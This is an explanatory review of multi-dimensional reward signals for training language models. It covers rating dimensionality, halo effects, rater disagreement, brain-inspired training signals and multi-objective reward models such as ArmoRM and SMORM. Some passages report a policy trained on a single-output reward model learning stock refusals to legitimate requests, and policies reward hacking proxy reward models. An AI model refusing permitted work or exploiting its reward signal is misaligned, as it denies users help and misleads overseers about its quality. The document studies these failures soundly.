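Suppose five scales all correlate with each other at 0.8. The largest eigenvalue is $1 + 4 \times 0.8 = 4.2$ and the other four are each $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. The five eigenvalues sum to 5 and their squares sum to 17.8, so $D = 25/17.8$, or about 1.4. For fifteen scales correlated at 0.3, the largest eigenvalue is 5.2 and the other fourteen are each 0.7, so $D = 225/33.9$, or about 6.6.

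The same number follows directly from the correlations. With $n$ scales and an average squared correlation of $\overline{r^2}$ between pairs,

$$D = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

If every pair of scales correlates at $r$, $D$ cannot exceed $1/r^2$, however many scales are added. At $r = 0.8$ the limit is about 1.6, so a hundred scales would give only a slightly higher $D$ than five. At $r = 0.3$ the limit is about 11.

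HelpSteer2 has unusually good figures for testing this. The table shows how each attribute correlates with helpfulness and how well raters agreed on that attribute. The agreement figures are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data |
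|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

These four correlations alone limit the effective number to 3.4, and any correlation among the other attributes would lower it further. Raters agree well on helpfulness and correctness, but those two attributes measure nearly the same thing. Raters agree less on the attributes that add new information, and verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness.

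Agreement on coherence is low partly because models have improved. The average response scored 3.6 out of 4 for coherence, which leaves little variation to agree about. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) found the same with clarity in AI-written feedback to students, because modern models nearly always write clearly. The number of dimensions in that study also depended on the researchers' judgement. One standard rule suggested different numbers of factors for the human and the AI ratings, and the researchers settled on five for both after looking at the plotted eigenvalues.

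Other rating schemes vary widely in how many distinct things they measure. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) derived six criteria, including urgency and encouragement, from trainers' comments to surgeons and had GPT-4o score the comments on each. The average correlation between criteria was 0.26 and the highest was 0.63. These figures imply an effective number of at most 4.3. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel scored ten products on nine scales. The scales were so closely correlated that the paper estimates they measured about one and a half things. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.98, which implies an average correlation of about 0.84 and an effective number near 1.3.

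Ten products are too few for a reliable estimate, though. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* reports that this formula is badly biased in small samples. With ten products, even nine unrelated scales would show some correlation by chance, and the formula would give about 4.8 dimensions instead of nine.

Noise has the opposite effect and raises the effective number. Suppose five qualities have a true correlation of 0.8 with each other, but half the variation in each rating is random error. The measured correlation falls to 0.4, and the effective number rises from 1.4 to about 3, even though the ratings contain less information. Five columns of random numbers would have an effective number of 5. A high effective number is therefore weak evidence that raters judge separate qualities, unless they also agree with each other on each scale.

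A scale can still be useful when another scale accounts for most of its variation. Helpfulness accounts for about 89% of the variation in HelpSteer2's correctness scores, and the remaining 11% includes answers that seemed helpful but were wrong. Such answers may be rare in the data but become common once a policy is trained on the helpfulness score. The correlation was measured on answers people rated, and it may not hold for the answers the trained policy produces.

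### The halo effect

Ratings of different qualities can correlate because the qualities occur together, since a writer with good grammar often has good arguments too. They can also correlate because the rater forms an overall impression and lets it influence every rating, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920 as the halo effect. If the ratings reflect only that overall impression, a reward profile gives no more information than a single score.

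Hosking and colleagues detected the halo effect by showing raters answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer deserves low marks for relevance, but being off-topic does not make it factually wrong or self-contradictory. Raters marked it down for both anyway. They did not penalise it for repetition, refusal or bad formatting, so the halo effect appeared in the qualities that take more effort to check. Agreement was also higher for refusals (0.94) than for factual errors (0.64), on a different measure from the one in the table.

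Tone can similarly distort a specific rating. When the team told models to write assertively, crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors that the team had found. A separate factuality rating from these crowdworkers would have missed the same errors.

Halo is hard to measure in ordinary ratings because nobody knows how strongly the true qualities correlate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied 12 language models grading student essays, using a statistical model to account for each essay's quality and each grader's harshness. The raw correlations between a grader's sub-scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. After this adjustment, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, so much of the raw correlation reflected real differences between essays.

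Trained human graders showed at least as much halo as the models under the same calculation. On one set of essays, the two humans had halo scores of 0.36 and 0.47, while the typical model scored 0.19. But the results depend heavily on the method. The same humans had scored between 0.00 and 0.07 on those essays when the researcher analysed them without the models, and he considers the comparison unresolved.

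He also tested a remedy, which was to ask a model about each quality in a separate request. This roughly halved the halo, from 0.31 to 0.16, and helped five of the six models he tried. *A Capability Framework* recommends a similar approach for human raters, with each dimension scored in a separate session or by a separate panel. Separate panels cost more but seem safer, because people remember their earlier opinion of an answer.

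Halo also makes it easy to overrate a model that predicts several scores. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of language learners' writing, notes that a system can match human ratings on every scale just by tracking overall proficiency. To show that the system has learned the individual scales, researchers need cases where a learner's ratings differ from one scale to another.

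### What disagreement between raters hides

Two raters can reach opposite verdicts because they weight qualities differently or because they score them differently. In the ice example, one rater gives answer A 9 for correctness and 2 for humour, and gives B 4 and 8. With 80% of the weight on correctness and 20% on humour, A wins by 7.6 to 4.8. A second rater gives the same scores but puts 80% of the weight on humour, so B wins by 7.2 to 3.4. A third rater uses the first rater's weights but misses B's mistake about density and gives B 9 for correctness, so B wins by 8.8 to 7.6.

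The second and third raters cast the same vote for different reasons, which a developer can distinguish only by looking at their scores on separate dimensions. The second has different taste, so the developer might let users choose a funnier assistant. The third has made an error, so the developer should discount the vote or find a rater who knows some physics.

Raters often disagree about which answer is better. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously released only combined labels. Raters split on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, even after the team set aside cases where everyone's preference was slight. The team then read a sample of the splits and judged what had caused each one, allowing for more than one cause. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and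 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting in 20% and 32%, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and factual or other errors in 14% and 24%.

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and not from mistakes. This is a reasonable reading, but they inferred the causes from the answers, and their own labels agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6. The errors category is also ambiguous, because some people may not have noticed an error, while others noticed it and didn't mind.

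Standard data cleaning removes much of this evidence. The HelpSteer2 team kept the three ratings closest to each other and eventually discarded about half of all annotations, which is part of why agreement rose so much. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) filtered direct comparisons in a similar way, on a scale from −3 to 3. If four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the pair was too divided to keep. If three gave −1, −1 and 1, the average rounded to zero and the pair was left out of training. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) again averages the three closest scores. Such filtering deletes the pairs that would show where tastes differ, though it makes sense if dissent is noise.

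Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on such labels scored the two answers about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority did not fix this.

Movva and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that people weigh the same quality differently. In one dataset, they had enough choices from individual raters to estimate personal weights. Most raters preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and opinions varied about twice as much on this as on any other feature. Raters can hardly be perceiving this feature differently, because it is easy to see whether an answer uses paragraphs or bullet points. Learning each person's weight for that one feature improved predictions of their later choices, but only by about one percentage point after 16 conversations.

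## The brain's many training signals as a model

Rating forms seem to capture only a few separate qualities, partly because a rater's overall impression affects all of their answers. The brain may keep its reactions much more separate. Some researchers think it learns from hundreds of specialised signals, and that AI training should do something similar.

Adam Marblestone, who used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, argues in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have neglected training signals, which determine what a system learns to do. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he adds that researchers like mathematically simple signals, such as how well a model predicts the next word. The brain may instead have evolved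 many specific signals that train its different areas at different stages of development.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Marblestone builds on a theory by Steven Byrnes, who suggested the list of 15 or so reactions that a brain recording might reveal. In *Two subsystems*, a post from his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes splits the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. The learning subsystem makes up over 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are random early in life and become useful through experience.

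The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It runs mostly innate rules, such as "when cold, get goosebumps", and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason a squirrel learns to bury nuts while a person learns to seek status, even though their cortexes use roughly similar learning algorithms.

Innate rules cannot refer directly to anything a person learns. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire will probably feel ashamed, but the hypothalamus does not represent the concept of a scientist. Evolution also could not have wired shame to the right neurons in advance, because which neurons come to represent "scientist" depends on what each person learns.

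Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, that each learn to predict a particular innate reaction. Marblestone explains the idea with laughter, which many biologists think evolved as a signal of play. The innate rule is roughly to laugh at mild signs of danger when nothing is seriously wrong, so tickling makes a baby laugh. An assessor takes input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict the laugh. Connections that improve the prediction persist, and the rest weaken.

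As the child comes to understand teasing and awkward silences, the assessor can use those concepts too. Eventually a joke about a tax inspector can trigger laughter, although the innate rule contains nothing about tax. The laughter then trains the learning subsystem to treat such situations as playful or safe.

Marblestone reports that Byrnes expects perhaps hundreds to thousands of these assessors, including ones for goosebumps, crying and fleeing a predator. That number is a guess, since Marblestone says in the interview that nobody knows basic facts such as how many kinds of assessor there are.

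Marblestone cites some anatomical support. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea of a steering subsystem full of special-purpose circuits. But the number of cell types doesn't show how many training signals there are, and many of these cells may control things like breathing or body temperature. Marblestone says the theory's details are far from validated, and that testing it without a better map of the brain would be a somewhat undirected search.

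### What dopamine neurons respond to

More direct evidence comes from dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn from rewards. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes the 1997 paper behind the standard theory. Monkeys saw a light and then received juice. At first, their dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, the neurons fired at the light instead, and their activity dipped if no juice followed. The neurons seemed to signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In the simplest version of the theory, they all send the same number, much as RLHF gives a response one score.

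Fruit flies don't fit that version. Marblestone says they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a learning centre. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which different fly dopamine neurons responded to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli. This is the clearest biological example of separate training signals working in parallel, though it involves about 20 signals rather than thousands.

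Mammals also have varied dopamine neurons. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* compares them to the fly's, citing subtypes that respond to threat, novelty or movement. However, differences in how these neurons respond do not always reflect differences in reward.

In a 2019 study led by Ilana Witten, mice ran through a virtual maze while towers appeared on the left and right, and earned a reward by turning towards the side with more towers. As the mice ran, some dopamine neurons responded to the towers and others to the mouse's position or movements. The standard theory could not explain these recordings, although Witten's colleague Nathaniel Daw had expected it to.

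Their team then proposed that each neuron calculates a prediction error from only the few features it receives. For example, a neuron with information about towers on the left responds to how much a new left tower changes the expected reward. The recordings supported this proposal. Neurons that responded to towers on one side did so more strongly when that side already had more towers, so that another one made a correct turn more likely.

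In this model, every neuron receives the same reward, and the errors of all the neurons add up to the standard single error. The real neurons also responded fairly uniformly when the reward arrived. The neurons therefore differ in which clue they use to predict one reward. In AI training, this is closer to working out which sentence earned an answer its overall score than to scoring correctness and humour separately.

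Other findings are harder to reduce to a single reward. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed either the number or the flavour of the drops that rats expected. Dopamine neurons fired more in response to both extra drops and a new flavour, so they signalled surprise about what the reward was as well as how much of it came.

Researchers still disagree about what dopamine signals. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a 2019 review, contrasts the varied dopamine activity seen during movement with a reward prediction error that looks much the same in every neuron. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, say the original theory is probably too simple but defend a modified version. According to The Transmitter, rival groups think dopamine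 tracks novelty, sets how fast an animal learns, or prompts it to look back for what caused an important event. If one of those groups is right, much of the variety in dopamine activity has little to do with separate rewards. Joshua Dudman, who favours the learning-rate account, also objects that Daw and Witten's model matches the data only qualitatively.

### A separate value for each need

The best argument for separate signals is that an animal's needs change. In one experiment, rats learned to associate one lever with sweet juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. Researchers then induced a state that mimics salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before they could discover that salt now tasted good.

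Millidge and colleagues explain this with a model that learns a separate value for each type of reward and combines them only when the animal has to choose:

$$V(x) = \sum_i m_i V_i(x)$$

Here $V_i(x)$ is how much reward of type $i$ the animal expects from situation $x$, and $m_i$ is how much it currently needs that type. The table applies the formula to the two levers, with made-up numbers. The weight on sugar is always 1, and the weight on salt rises from −1 to 2 when the rat lacks salt.

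| Lever | Expected sugar | Expected salt | Value normally | Value when short of salt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sugar | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Salt | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

A learner that stores one value per lever has only the −1 for salt, and must taste salt again before that value can change. But Millidge and colleagues show that if the weights never change, their model gives exactly the same values as a learner with a single reward. So in this model, the benefit of separate values comes entirely from the ability to reweight them.

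Vamplew and colleagues saw the same advantage in keeping an AI system's scores separate, but this advantage matters only when priorities change in a way that can't be inferred from the prompt. A reward model that reads the prompt can already learn that jokes suit a limerick and not a legal question. Even when priorities change, the reweighted values are exact only for the way the agent behaved while it learned them. If the new priorities require different behaviour, the agent still has to learn it.

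The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons should respond more strongly to particular types of reward. To test this, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed the only suitable published recordings they knew of, from 19 neurons in one monkey. The monkey saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. All 19 neurons responded to how much the monkey valued the coming reward. In 7 of them, the response also depended on whether the reward was juice or banana, compared with about one expected by chance. One neuron's activity fell below its resting level when the monkey saw the picture for a large piece of banana, even though this was the monkey's second-favourite reward.

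Most of the neurons responded to a mixture of the two, so the brain doesn't seem to have separate sets of neurons for food and drink. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* uses a simulation to show that dopamine could in principle carry an error with many components, even though it spreads widely through the striatum and might seem to blur separate signals. Whether real brains use dopamine this way has yet to be tested.

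### Simulated agents with several needs

Simulations can test more directly whether separate rewards help an agent learn. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built a small grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent had four internal levels, such as water and sugar, and each fell steadily unless the agent visited the matching resource. All four levels started at 0.5, and the agent's task was to raise them to 5 and keep them there.

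One agent was a single network that received one reward for reducing its overall distance from the targets. The other had four smaller networks that together had about as many parameters as the single network. All four received the full input, but each was rewarded for only one level. To choose a move, the agent added up the values that the four networks gave each option.

The agent with four networks reached stable levels sooner. It also needed almost no random exploration, whereas the single network did well only after a long period of random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that having separate needs makes the agent explore without random moves. When the agent goes to water because it is thirsty, the network that handles hunger also gets data from a new part of the grid.

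Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far above anything either agent had seen. The agent with four networks kept its other levels steady, but the agent with one network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because the two agents' rewards also differed in their mathematics. The single reward depended on the square root of the sum of the four distances, each raised to the fourth power. Normally, if one level is off by 1 and the rest are on target, correcting it earns a reward of 1. With another level stuck 15 units from its target, the same correction earns

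$$\sqrt{15^4 + 1^4} - \sqrt{15^4} \approx 0.002$$

In the other agent, the network responsible for that level would still receive a reward of 1. The single network may have failed because its reward for regulating the other three levels fell almost to zero, rather than because it was a single network. Training it on the sum of the four separate rewards would have made the comparison fairer.

### Choice still needs a common scale

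Dulberg and colleagues' agent and Millidge and colleagues' model both add up the separate values at the end. Byrnes thinks something like this is unavoidable. Somebody deciding between the couch and the gym has to do one or the other, so the brain must weigh the considerations against each other. He says a single reward signal is the only solution he has heard that makes sense to him. Acting on the most urgent need would still require the brain to compare how urgent the needs are.

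Byrnes's theory includes an overall evaluation of each thought. One Thought Assessor predicts the thought's valence, roughly how good or bad it is overall. The steering subsystem can use this prediction or override it based on the other assessors. In the salt experiment, the valence assessor would predict a negative valence, but another assessor would predict the taste of salt. The steering subsystem, which also detects the body's lack of salt, would then make the overall evaluation positive.

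A single number can still favour a balance, as in the earlier example of three answers. Byrnes suggests a reward equal to the logarithm of eating plus the logarithm of social status. Each extra unit of either adds less reward than the one before, so an agent does best by pursuing both.

Dulberg and colleagues cite a paper that argues against the idea that the brain has a common currency. But even the models that learn values separately combine them to make a choice. These models support keeping scores separate during learning and combining them late, which is more modest than doing without a single score.

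### Whose reactions train whom

In Byrnes's theory, a person's innate signals train that person's own brain, so someone who feels embarrassed may learn to act differently. A rater's reactions, whether she reports them or a sensor records them, would train a different system. A model trained on her embarrassment learns only which answers cause it. The model could use that to avoid saying foolish things, or to phrase them in a way that doesn't bother her.

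Marblestone describes a third way to use the brain, in which a model learns to predict brain activity instead of treating it as an innate reward or a rating. For example, developers could train an image classifier to predict both the label "cat" and the brain activity of a person looking at the picture. The hope is that the classifier would represent cats more as people do, and so handle unfamiliar images better. The brain data would give the model much more information per example, but it wouldn't show which answers people approve of.

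Byrnes's theory gives more reason to expect richer signals to improve a system's motives than its abilities. In Patel's interview, Marblestone summarizes Byrnes's view that an intelligent system needs far fewer innate signals than one with humanlike ethics. Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential for intelligence but social instincts are not, since some highly capable people seem to lack the usual ones.

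Even that may not apply to today's AI. Byrnes expects developers to move from language models to more brainlike systems that keep learning. Marblestone says that if language models turn out to be enough, we can't learn much about AI safety from the theory. He also warns that someone who perfectly understood how the brain steers itself might still not know how to steer a superintelligence.

### Assessor heads for language models

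*Brain-inspired LLM alignment*, an online forum post, tries to apply Byrnes's theory to language models anyway. It proposes adding several output layers, or heads, to a model, each predicting one narrow quality, such as honesty or harmlessness. A function written by people would combine the predictions into a single valence.

The model would write several candidates for its next thought, each about a sentence long, and the heads would score them. The system would add the best candidate to the text the model is working from if its valence was positive. If the valence was very high and the thought called for an action, such as sending a message, the system would carry out that action.

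The heads would learn from labels written by other AI systems, starting early in the model's training on internet text. The post expresses doubt that later fine-tuning can reliably confine a model to one kind of behaviour. It also predicts that narrow training would make the heads easier to interpret and harder to exploit through reward hacking.

The claim about interpretation is plausible, because if the honesty head gives a false statement a high score, a developer can see which head went wrong. The claim about reward hacking is less convincing, because a narrow score can have loopholes too, as OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward did. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates also favours those that a head has overrated.

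The proposal also leaves out a safeguard in Byrnes's theory. In the brain, an assessor that predicts a laugh is corrected if no laugh follows. The proposed heads would get no such corrections while the model is in use. These corrections don't fully protect people, though. Marblestone suggests that addiction may be a case of the brain's evaluations getting stuck in a loop.

The post reports no experiment. Its author planned to build a generator of synthetic training data first, and thought that training the heads during pre-training was the part of the proposal furthest from current research. The more conventional part, a reward model that predicts several scores, is already in use.

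## Reward models that predict several scores

An ordinary reward model is a language model with one extra layer on top. The language model reads the prompt and the response and produces a long list of numbers, $h$. The extra layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers, which is the score. To predict a reward profile, developers only need to give the extra layer a separate set of weights for each dimension. All the outputs share one language model, so predicting 19 scores takes hardly more computing than predicting one.

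### Learning from ratings

Suppose raters gave the dull answer about ice 9 for correctness, 10 for following the length limit and 2 for humour, and the network predicts 6, 9 and 5. The usual loss adds up the squared errors, which are 9, 1 and 9, for a total of 19. Training then raises the prediction for correctness and lowers the one for humour. In general, the loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k m_k \left(w_k^\top h - r_k\right)^2$$

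Here $r_k$ is the raters' score on dimension $k$, $w_k$ is the set of weights for that dimension, and $m_k$ is 1 if anyone rated that dimension and 0 otherwise. A missing rating adds nothing to the loss, so developers can merge datasets with ratings on different dimensions.

Training a reward model on ratings gives its scores a set scale, which Bradley-Terry training does not. HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al., Nvidia) reports that its best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard test. Such a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The paper's models trained on ratings mostly stayed within the raters' scale of 0 to 4, so a developer could use one to discard every answer that scores below 3.

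Squared error is less suited to picking the better of two answers. Suppose raters gave two answers 3 and 2. A model that predicts 2.4 and 2.6 ranks them the wrong way round, but its squared-error loss is only 0.72. A model that predicts 4 and 3 ranks them correctly and has the lower Bradley-Terry loss, but its squared-error loss is 2. *MASPRM* (2025) compared the two losses in a reward model that scores the intermediate steps of cooperating AI agents. Bradley-Terry did better on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 9.6 points. Both versions had a single output, so when a model with several outputs does worse than a Bradley-Terry model, the cause may be the loss function rather than the extra dimensions.

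Like a single overall score, squared error hides disagreement between raters by averaging their scores. If half the raters give an answer 0 and half give it 4, the best prediction is 2. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaced the extra layer with a small generator that produces 32 possible reward profiles for each response. The helpfulness scores in these profiles formed separate clusters for 63.2% of the responses that had received both low and high ratings. They also formed separate clusters for 37.6% of the responses on which raters nearly agreed, so clustering is only a rough sign of disagreement.

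### Weights that depend on the prompt

A reward model that predicts several scores must still combine them into one number to rank answers. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe ArmoRM, which predicts 19 scores and chooses how to weight them for each prompt. They started with an existing single-score model trained on preferences, froze its language model, and fitted only a new layer with 19 outputs. The ratings came from eight datasets, some scored by humans and others by GPT-4. The team kept similar qualities separate when different judges had scored them under different rules, so helpfulness appears twice among the 19 scores.

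A second small network, the gate, takes the prompt as input and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The team trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten sets of preference pairs. In a made-up example, the gate might put 0.7 on correctness, 0.2 on length and 0.1 on humour for the question about ice. The dull answer, rated 9, 10 and 2, then scores 8.5, and the funny one, rated 4, 2 and 8, scores 4.0. If the user had asked for a joke about ice, weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would give the dull answer 3.5 and the funny one 7.0.

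The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so ArmoRM scores every answer to a given prompt with the same weighted sum, which can still miss a balanced answer.

Most of the 19 scores also rose with length. The team corrected each one by subtracting a multiple of the predicted verbosity, choosing the multiple so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes a bias towards padding, but it may also remove credit from answers that are longer for good reason.

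ArmoRM's developers wanted a reward model whose reasons people could inspect, and it shows which scores and weights produced its final score. But *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, notes that no single direction in the network's internal numbers represents what ArmoRM rewards overall, because the weights change with the prompt.

RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers to a prompt higher. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on it, while the single-score model it started from scored 83.6. But ArmoRM had also been trained on more data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that its outputs were trained on about 585,000 rated examples and its gate on a million preference pairs.

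The simpler, single-score model does better overall on newer tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that the single-score model averaged 64.3 across six scores from five benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM. ArmoRM still led on RewardBench's successor but did worse on four of the other five scores. The paper also reports training the same policy with each reward model. The policy's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 59.4 to 71.5 with ArmoRM and to 73.6 with the single-score model.

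### A comparison on the same answers

ArmoRM and its rival learned from different data, so comparing their scores doesn't show what effect the extra dimensions had. The Nvidia team ran an early matched comparison in 2024. Three to five people judged each pair of answers in HelpSteer2. They first rated both answers on the dataset's five attributes, then said which was better and how strongly they preferred it, and finally explained why in writing. The team trained several kinds of reward model on these judgements, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

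| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench overall | Hard chat questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Choices between answers | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Choices, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Written justifications | 88.1 | 82.2 |

The weighted version multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether raters found the preferred response slightly better, better or much better. With this change, Bradley-Terry training performed about as well as training on ratings. The team concluded that the format of the labels matters little as long as the training uses all the information in them.

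The four extra attributes did not help overall, but the gap of 0.6 points is small. RewardBench has 2,985 questions, so an accuracy near 93% has a standard error of about half a point. The result is unsurprising, since correctness almost duplicates helpfulness in this dataset and the benchmark tests only whether a model can pick the better answer. RewardBench also doesn't test answers from a policy trained on the helpfulness score, where correctness ratings might matter more.

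The best result in the table came from combining ratings with choices, but those ratings covered helpfulness alone. What helped was a second way of asking about overall quality. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the choices contained information that the ratings had missed. (A further adjustment to the network's weights raised the score to 94.1.)

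The comparison may overstate how well single choices work, because everyone who made one had just rated both answers on five scales. People who have already thought about correctness and coherence may choose more carefully than people who only pick a winner. The experiment matched the data, but it didn't show what raters would have chosen if they had only picked a winner, which costs less.

To test the justifications, the team trained a model to read both answers, write an explanation and then name the winner. It scored 88.1, up from 84.0 for the same language model without this training, but a version that named the winner without explaining scored 90.0. The explanations raised accuracy from 80.0 to 82.2 on hard chat questions, which most resemble the training data, but lowered it from 90.9 to 84.9 on mathematics and code. The team suspects that a network can work out why one answer is better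 more effectively on its own than by learning from people's explanations. The team also warns that the data covered only about 6,600 tasks and that raters wrote in whatever form they liked, so more structured explanations might do better.

### Learning an overall score and attributes together

RewardBench measures how well a reward model judges a fixed set of answers. But during training, a policy can find new answers that the reward model overrates. Zhang and colleagues tested whether attribute scores make such answers harder to find.

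Their model, SMORM, has one output for overall preference and several for attributes, all on a shared language model. It trains on the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top (h_c - h_r)\big) + \lVert W_M^\top h_m - \mathbf{r} \rVert^2$$

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss for a chosen response $c$ and a rejected response $r$, using the overall output's weights $w_S$. The second part is the squared error on the attribute ratings $\mathbf{r}$ of a response $m$, using the attribute weights $W_M$. The two parts can use different prompts and responses, so developers can add a small set of rated responses to a large set of ordinary preferences.

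For the main experiment, the preferences came from Skywork80K, which has about 80,000 pairs, and the ratings came from HelpSteer2. Both the reward model and the policy started from Gemma 2B, a small language model. The researchers trained the policy on 20,000 prompts from a third collection, Unified-Feedback, so the reward model had to score answers to kinds of prompt it hadn't been trained on. They also removed the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model.

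To check for reward hacking, they compared the proxy score, which training optimizes, with a gold score that training never used. The gold score came from a larger reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. If the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the proxy reward model.

They also tested best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The policy doesn't change, but a larger $n$ gives the reward model more chances to select an answer it overrates. They varied $n$ from 1 to 405.

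SMORM had a higher gold score than all the alternatives in both tests, even when the researchers used only its overall score. Learning to predict attributes had therefore made the overall score harder to exploit. A method that separated only length from quality did worse, and its gold score fell during policy training.

A simpler approach is to train a single-score model and a multi-attribute model separately and average their scores. This worked during policy training, where the gold score rose steadily, but in best-of-n selection the average did worse than the single-score model alone. The researchers attribute this to the multi-attribute model, which scored responses poorly because it had little training data. Adding dimensions can therefore make a reward system worse if the model predicts them badly.

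Style caused part of the problem. The researchers examined pairs of answers written in the same style that differed only in key facts. Complexity scores should barely differ within such pairs, but in the separately trained multi-attribute model, the differences had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness. Averaging the attributes added this noise to the overall score. Joint training cut the variance to 0.11 for complexity and 0.62 for helpfulness.

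The gold score also comes from a model, so it helps that a different judge, GPT-4o, favored SMORM too. In comparisons on 500 prompts, it preferred the SMORM-trained policy's answers 75.7% of the time and those of the policy trained on an ordinary single score 23.8% of the time. SMORM's advantage depended on the reward model being weak. With the larger Mistral 7B as the reward model, the ordinary single score showed no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts.

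*Pragma-VL* (2026) reports a more severe failure of a single-output reward model, in a system that answers questions about images. The policy trained on it learned to give stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests, and performed far worse than before this training. A reward model with parallel outputs for separate objectives worked much better. A third design, which first learned the separate objectives and then combined them, brought only marginal gains, so the arrangement of the outputs also mattered.

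### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why SMORM's overall score works nearly as well alone as with the attribute scores. Let $r_s$ be the overall score and $r_m$ the average of the predicted attribute scores. Then for every response,

$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$$

A high overall score therefore guarantees a minimum average across the attribute scores. The proof simplifies the problem by replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error. With this change, the constant $c$ is the average lead of chosen over rejected responses in attribute score, divided by their average lead in overall score.

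Suppose chosen responses lead by 2 points overall and by 0.5 points on the attribute average, so $c$ is 0.25, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.3. A response with an overall score of 4 must have an attribute average of at least 0.7. For a response with an overall score of 2, the minimum is only 0.2, although its average could still be higher than the first response's.

The theorem assumes a positive correlation, which here means that the responses people choose have a higher total attribute score on average. This is reasonable for helpfulness and correctness. It is less obvious for verbosity and complexity, which people often dislike, but the assumption applies only to the total. If chosen and rejected responses had the same average total, $c$ would be zero and a high overall score would add no guarantee about the attribute scores.

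Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is weak. The proof does not ensure that $\varepsilon$ is small, and an average can stay the same while correctness falls and verbosity rises. More importantly, the theorem concerns predicted attribute scores, so a policy that produces answers the attribute outputs also overrate would still satisfy it.

The proof also treats the language model's internal numbers as fixed, so it can't show that training on attributes improves them. A second theorem addresses this using the fact that each extra label carries some information about the parameters the outputs share, so joint training should estimate those parameters more precisely. The argument assumes plenty of data and a network that can fit both tasks without compromise. In practice there was some compromise. When the attribute loss had ten times the weight of the preference loss, the overall score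 did slightly worse than an ordinary single score.

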